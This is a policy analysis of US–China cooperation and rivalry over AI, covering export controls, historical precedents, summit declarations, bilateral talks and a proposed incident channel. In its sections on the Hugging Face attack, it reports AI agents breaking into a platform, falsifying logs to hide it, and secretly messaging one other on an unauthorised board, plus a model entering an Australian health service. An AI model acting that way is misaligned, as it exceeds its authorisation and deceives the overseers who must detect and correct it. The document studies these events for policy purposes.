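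Lind and Mastanduno draw several lessons for chip controls. One is that the list of restricted goods tends to grow, because civilian technology has military uses and politicians want to look tough. The remote-access rule of November 2026, issued after they wrote, fits that prediction. Another is that technology leaks, and China is much better at using it than the Soviet Union was. They also suggest that scarcity may speed up Chinese innovation, but their evidence for this is weak, since nobody knows what Chinese developers would have achieved with better chips. They quote an expert's estimate that a Chinese company could need at least 3,000 of the weaker chips it could buy to match 1,000 of the restricted ones.

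Their third lesson, probably the most important for cooperation, is that controls cause disputes among allies. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so these allies have more to lose than CoCom's members did. Washington also negotiates with each government separately. Chinese companies used the delay between American and allied restrictions to stockpile equipment. A standing group could shorten such delays, but Lind and Mastanduno advise against a new CoCom because some allies might refuse to join if they had to choose sides openly.

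Researchers also disagree about whether governments can trade export controls for other concessions. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* claims that governments historically never treated controls as bargaining chips. Lind and Mastanduno's history contradicts this, because some American officials wanted to ease export controls to encourage the Soviet Union to agree to arms control. Washington could similarly offer to ease controls on China in exchange for limits on AI. But allies that had given up sales for the sake of security might object if Washington then made its own deal giving China access to the same technology.

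### What the lasting arrangements had in common

| Case | Who competed | What they shared | What held it together | What broke or strained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science around the First World War | Allied and Central countries | Journals and conferences | Benefits to individual scientists | War, then the boycott |
| Space station | The United States and Russia | A station and transport to it | Neither could run it alone | Threats to leave and disputes over leaks |
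| Ozone | CFC producers and their governments | Production limits and money for poorer countries | Trade penalties, the fund and substitutes | Illegal production |
| CoCom | The Western and Soviet blocs, and Western exporters | A list of restricted exports | A common enemy and American influence | Profitable sales and disputes over enforcement |

Cooperation was strongest when a participant that left would soon suffer for it, as with the space station and trade under the Montreal Protocol. By contrast, a scientist who stopped reading enemy journals might publish less for years without knowing why, and a company that broke CoCom's rules made money. Governments, like the companies that miss standards meetings, respond more readily to losses they can see.

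Cooperation also worked better when participants could detect a breach early. Everyone would notice if Russia abandoned the station, and scientists could measure CFCs in the air. CoCom's members had much more trouble detecting secret sales.

Rivals tend to restrict shared work unless it adds little to the other side's power. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged a docking design but not their missile technology. Research collaboration between the United States and China now follows a similar, though imperfect, pattern. The Quincy Institute found that over a decade, the two countries' joint papers on seismic imaging rose by about 42 per cent, while those on advanced neural-network applications fell by about 54 per cent. But joint papers on urban transport also fell, by almost 46 per cent, with no obvious military reason.

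Timing may matter too. Apollo–Soyuz, the space station and the Montreal Protocol began when relations between Washington and Moscow were fairly good or improving. CoCom began in a period of hostility, but its members were on the same side. Four well-known cases cannot prove that any of these conditions is necessary, particularly since several often occurred together.

### Whether AI promises too much power

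A sceptic can object that none of these technologies offered as much power as AI is expected to bring. A government might share a space station or give up a refrigerant and still refuse to share a technology that it expects to determine who dominates the world.

The objection is partly wrong about the history, but the counterexamples strengthen it. Chemistry was essential to power in the First World War, when German factories used a new process to make nitrogen compounds for explosives after the British blockade cut off imports from Chile. Scientific ties in chemistry broke down along with all the others. Western officials later regarded microelectronics as essential to their military lead over the Soviet Union, and their governments cooperated on it mainly to keep it from the Soviets. The historical record therefore gives little reason to expect the United States and China to share their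 most powerful AI.

This history gives more reason to hope for cooperation that does not affect each side's main capabilities. AI developers might be able to discuss an accident without sharing their models, just as NASA and Roscosmos can discuss a leak without sharing missile designs. Even this would be difficult if the details of the accident revealed how a secret system worked.

As in the assurance game, higher stakes can make an AI race more dangerous as well as more tempting. A government that expects AI to be extremely powerful could therefore reasonably support limits on the technology, but only if it also thinks AI is extremely dangerous.

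Governments may need stronger evidence of that danger than they needed for CFCs. Scientists had not yet firmly established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Governments could act on incomplete evidence partly because replacing the chemicals was cheap compared with the possible harm. They would lose far more by giving up the most capable AI if the warnings turned out to be wrong.

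## AI agreements and institutions since 2023

In November 2023, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. Governments have since held more summits and created several new bodies. If liberal institutionalists are right, these summits and bodies should help rivals cooperate by supplying information, monitoring what members do or attaching consequences to broken promises.

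### What the two countries joined

| Date | Arrangement | United States | China | Information supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Military AI summit, The Hague | Endorsed | Endorsed | General views |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed | Led to an international scientific report |
| May 2024 | Bilateral talks, Geneva | Took part | Took part | Private views on risks |
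| September 2024 | Military AI summit, Seoul | Endorsed | Did not endorse | General views |
| November 2024 | Biden–Xi statement on nuclear decisions | Affirmed | Affirmed | Each side's stated position |
| November 2024 | Network of AI safety institutes | Founding member | Not a member | Joint tests and testing methods |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Refused | Endorsed | General views |
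| July 2025 | World AI Cooperation Organization | Did not back it | Proposed it | Planned exchanges of skills and technology |
| August 2025 | UN scientific panel and global dialogue | Later voted against the panel's members | Supported | A yearly scientific report and a yearly meeting |
| February 2026 | Military AI summit, A Coruña | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | General views |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed | Voluntary exchanges of practice |

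None of these arrangements lets one government inspect another's AI work or sets a penalty for breaking a commitment, and most don't contain a commitment specific enough to break. The information they provide is mostly about AI in general. The scientific report that followed Bletchley reviews published research, and the UN panel has a similar task, so the US government learns little from either about what Chinese laboratories are building. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, these arrangements would hardly shorten the time that cheating goes undetected.

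The United States and China both endorsed the declarations at Bletchley and, more than two years later, New Delhi, although their rivalry had become fiercer in between, so they have not steadily retreated from AI agreements. Both texts were broad and non-binding, which probably made them easier to accept. Support for agreements on military AI has declined. Both countries endorsed the text at The Hague, only the United States endorsed the one in Seoul, and neither endorsed the one in A Coruña.

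Some American refusals had little to do with distrust of China. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the Paris summit's statement, and Vice President JD Vance warned there that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. In February 2026, the UN General Assembly approved the 40 members of its scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, connects this attitude to Washington's view of the AI race. The Biden administration thought the United States could lead the race without necessarily winning it, whereas the Trump administration thinks it can and should win. A government that thinks it should win has a reason to reject common rules even with friendly countries, because the rules might slow it down.

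Competition can therefore reduce cooperation without first reducing trust. Werbach expects China's influence in international organisations to grow as the United States dismisses them, although the organisations may then matter less. Beijing has encouraged this shift. After the September 2026 summit, a Chinese spokesman called for the UN to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

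### Cooperation within blocs

The most practical work has taken place among governments that are already on good terms. At Bletchley, China endorsed the general declaration but did not join the smaller group of governments that backed a statement on testing models. Nine countries and the European Union founded the network of AI safety institutes a year later, and their experts have tested models together. China created a counterpart to the institutes in 2025 but remains outside the network.

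Some people conclude that rivalry strengthens cooperation within each bloc but divides the blocs. Allies worry less about whether their partners gain more than they do, and a common rival gives them something to cooperate on, as it did in CoCom, the Cold War export-control committee.

The State Department launched Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI and supply chains, in December 2025. On 15 November 2026 the United States signed a declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). They agreed to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure together, to help enforce one another's rules and to set up working groups. The State Department has proposed five groups, including one on AI security. The declaration goes further than most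 of the summit texts because helping to enforce a partner's export rules would require members to change what they do.

The signatories defined sensitive technologies partly by what "hostile actors" could gain from them. They did not name China, but Beijing understood that the phrase included it. The next day Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, objected to "exclusive groupings" in AI.

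However, rivalry has not made the bloc especially harmonious. Within a day of the signing, Washington issued a chip rule that also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, a signatory. The United States also refused to endorse the A Coruña text on military AI, which several of its allies supported. America's partners seem to cooperate best on keeping technology from China and securing supplies. They have a harder time getting Washington to agree to limits on the bloc's own AI, and a Chinese threat gives Washington no reason to accept them.

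### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The talks were not believed to have covered nuclear decisions, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. That November, Xi and President Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never made such a statement before, and Washington had been pressing it for months to discuss nuclear arms. Werbach describes the statement as a signed agreement, but the White House said only that the two leaders "affirmed" the need for human control. A Chinese government summary also included this, so both sides had put it in writing.

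Biden and Xi issued the statement despite disagreeing over chips. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that Xi used the same meeting to criticise American export controls, which he compared to high fences around a small yard. Little came of the statement over the next year and a half.

The talks resumed although the White House had recently accused Chinese organisations of stealing American AI technology on an "industrial scale" and Beijing had blocked Meta from buying an AI tool with Chinese founders. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Bessent said one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The superpowers shared a similar interest when they negotiated the NPT.

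On 20 September Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng talked in New York for about eight hours. The United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of incidents such as security threats, Gulf News' *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* reported. At the White House later that week, Trump and Xi approved the dialogue and an incident channel. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

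Washington calls this arrangement the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's Commerce Ministry said that the first session took place during the September trade talks. The American government, however, expected the inaugural talks in November. Anyone counting rounds of talks as a measure of cooperation would therefore get a different number from each government.

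According to the Commerce Ministry, the dialogue is part of the trade talks mechanism, which Bessent and He lead. This gives it powerful sponsors. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported that Kyle Chan of Brookings considers approval from Beijing's top leaders important. But trade officials may not be the best people to discuss why a model misbehaved. Before the dialogue began, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested discussing chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere.

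In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent a misunderstanding between the two countries' systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. That would be a significant step, since Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluation one of the riskier areas for rivals to work on together. However, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary did not mention model testing.

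It is unclear whether the November round took place. In September Bessent said that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, gave the date as 27 November and described preparations for the agenda and participant list. By the end of the month, neither government seems to have published an account of a meeting that day. The presidents did discuss AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, so officials could say this met the deadline. But the best-known result was the understanding on military AI, and the incident channel still had no published rules.

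### The Shenzhen understanding

Bessent is the main source for the understanding that humans must take part in major military decisions. Trump was vaguer, telling reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). China's account was vaguer still. Xi said that AI should always remain under human control (Global Times, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*), but the Chinese foreign ministry did not mention any limits on military systems (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*).

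The leaders could agree on a text that day when they wanted one. News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reported that after Trump and Xi met the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, all three issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". That sentence was easy to include because American and Soviet leaders had first agreed on it in 1985. Negotiators may have had too little time to write a new one about AI, or Beijing may not have wanted to confirm as much as Bessent announced.

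The Shenzhen understanding, as one government described it in 2026, covers every major operation. It is therefore broader than the 2024 Lima statement, which covers one kind of weapon, but less well documented, because both governments confirmed the Lima rule.

Neither government has said what counts as a major operation, or whether a commander would have to approve a campaign of 1,000 air strikes once or each strike separately. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could rely on a machine's recommendations. He also said that China's military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents. A rule strict enough to make much difference would remove some of that advantage.

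American policy gives similar reasons for caution about the understanding. In September the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Frudd reports that two Senate bills from June that would protect human judgment in the armed forces have not passed. The command is compatible with keeping humans in charge of major operations, but a change in American policy would be easier to credit to the understanding if Congress or the Pentagon had written its terms into a rule.

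### How an incident channel would work

An incident channel is supposed to stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. For it to work, a company has to detect that its AI system has done something dangerous and tell its own government. Officials there have to decide that it is serious enough to report, and then alert the other government, which has to respond sensibly.

| Step | What is still undefined |
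|---|---|
| The company detects the event | How closely developers must watch their own systems |
| Its government learns of it | Who must report, to which agency and how fast |
| The event meets a threshold | Which incidents count |
| The other government hears about it | Who staffs the channel and what they disclose |
| The other government responds | What it should do, and what it may ask for in return |

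The White House announced the US-China communication channel for AI incidents without saying when it would start, which incidents it would cover or what each country would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). By 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what should happen after an alert, EconoTimes reported.

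The first two steps depend on domestic law. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need systems requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives developers up to 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the state. That may be soon enough for regulators to learn from an accident, but it is far too slow to warn a foreign government while it is happening.

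Experts disagree about the threshold for an alert. Triolo suggests that an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country could trigger one. Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would give earlier warning, because an agent has to break into a hospital's network before it can shut the hospital down. But it would produce many more alerts, and each would reveal something about the sender's systems and their weaknesses.

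Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks an incident that affects nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders. A minor breach could probably go to technical staff, who could better judge whether the other side's explanation made sense.

Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without common criteria, one country could still mistake a technical fault for an attack, EconoTimes reports. A hotline call would not prove that the event was a fault, because an attacker could also make that call, just as it could promise restraint.

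An alert is more convincing if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything, because an attacker would rarely want to reveal a secret attack. Suppose Beijing thinks that 70 per cent of intrusions by American AI systems are accidents and 30 per cent are deliberate. Suppose it also thinks that Washington would send an early warning after 80 per cent of accidents, but after only 10 per cent of deliberate attacks, to pass them off as accidents. If an early warning arrives, Beijing should be 95 per cent confident that the intrusion was an accident.

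If no warning arrives, Beijing should lower its estimate of the probability of an accident from 70 to 34 per cent. A missing warning could therefore make an accident look more like an attack than it would if the channel did not exist. The danger is greatest if Beijing overestimates how fast American companies notice accidents. If Washington can actually warn Beijing after 20 per cent of accidents and would do so after 2 per cent of attacks, silence should lower the estimate only to 66 per cent. Each government would need to tell the other how much its companies can detect, but a company may not want its government to reveal how poorly the company monitors its models.

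### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models, shows how the channel might fail at its first step. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. According to VOA, nearly 700 of the agents broke into the platform and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs.

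OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

If the victim had been a Chinese company, OpenAI could not have told Washington that its agents were to blame until a week after the attack ended, so Washington could not have warned Beijing before then. Chinese investigators would have been studying a large, coordinated attack with falsified logs, and could reasonably have suspected American intelligence. Even a channel with excellent staff and a clear threshold would not have helped that week. After 20 July it could have carried OpenAI's explanation,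 but that would have helped only if Beijing believed it.

It is also unclear whether the real attack would have required an alert. It involved unauthorised access but was nothing like the hospital shutdown in Chan's example. The attacker and the victim were both American, but Chinese companies publish their open models on Hugging Face, so Beijing could argue that it should be told about an attack that might have affected them. The incident would fall outside a rule based on where the servers are, but could fall under one based on who might be harmed.

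OpenAI disclosed another incident that did cross a border. In June, one of its models entered private parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise, EconoTimes reports. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model obtained individual patients' records. Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's database instead, far fewer officials there would have believed OpenAI's explanation.

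Bessent's response to the Hugging Face attack could help with the last step. 信報財經新聞 reported that he held OpenAI's management responsible, not the agents, and said that laboratories could slow down whenever they chose. Washington would be more credible in telling Beijing that a company was at fault if it also penalised the company or made it stop the work. Otherwise, Beijing might suspect that Washington was content to let private companies probe Chinese networks.

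But in November Bessent, quoted by Frudd, claimed that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models, ignoring the attack he had blamed on OpenAI in September. Officials in both countries may notice the other country's accidents more readily than their own.

Open-weight models create a different gap. If somebody abroad uses a Chinese developer's open model in an attack, the developer may never find out, because the model runs on somebody else's computers. An incident channel that relies on companies to detect problems would work mainly for models that the companies run themselves. Since Chinese companies release many of their best models openly, American companies might report more incidents even if their models were no more dangerous.

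### Whether the cooperation has cost anything

An institutionalist can argue that rivalry does not simply drive out cooperation, because the American and Chinese governments cooperate on more AI issues than they did in 2024 even though their competition has become closer. China Daily reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that leading Chinese models trailed American ones on benchmark scores by about 15 per cent in early 2026, 9 per cent in May and 3 per cent after a release in September. Over the same months, the two governments agreed to start a dialogue and an incident channel.

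Fear of AI itself may explain the change better than institutions do. Before the May summit, the American company Anthropic had withheld a powerful model, Mythos, to keep hackers from exploiting it, and the Hugging Face attack came two months later. As in the game-theoretic models, a more frightening race can make cooperation attractive even if trust doesn't increase. The two governments had hardly any AI institutions to build on in early 2026, so these can't have contributed much.

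A sceptic would answer that both governments have agreed only to things that require almost no sacrifice. Neither has stopped a project, opened a laboratory or relaxed a restriction for the sake of AI safety. Trump said he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it destroyed trillions of dollars in value. He told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA. He thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

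The sceptic's description fits the record so far, though arrangements that require little of the parties can still be useful. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment hopes for something between cooperation and unrestrained competition, such as technical exchanges on how to test models that behave differently when they detect a test. Chan proposes "selective sharing", starting with limited information about incidents, some of it already public. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, thinks arms control is the wrong framework for now because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. He prefers to discuss standards and principles.

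The AI dialogue could develop into something like the safety talks between the American and Chinese navies. Under a 1998 agreement, officers from both countries meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They met in Shanghai in the same week as the Shenzhen summit and reviewed how well each side had followed the rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The AI dialogue has no agreed rules and no regular review of compliance. A separate group of defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, so the two militaries already have people who could help run an AI channel.

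But the naval talks also show how such channels can fail. Beijing cancelled that year's meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Cancelling let it show its anger while giving up very little and without risking trade. The AI channel would be just as easy to cancel in protest unless both governments came to depend on it. Triolo thinks it could stay useful in a tense period, depending on how well it protects sensitive information.

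Reporting an embarrassing accident would be the first clear sign that either government was willing to accept a disadvantage for the sake of this cooperation. If Washington told Beijing about an intrusion that Chinese officials had not discovered, it would reveal a weakness in an American model and invite demands for compensation. Beijing would take a similar risk by reporting a Chinese accident, and would also have to admit the failure at home.
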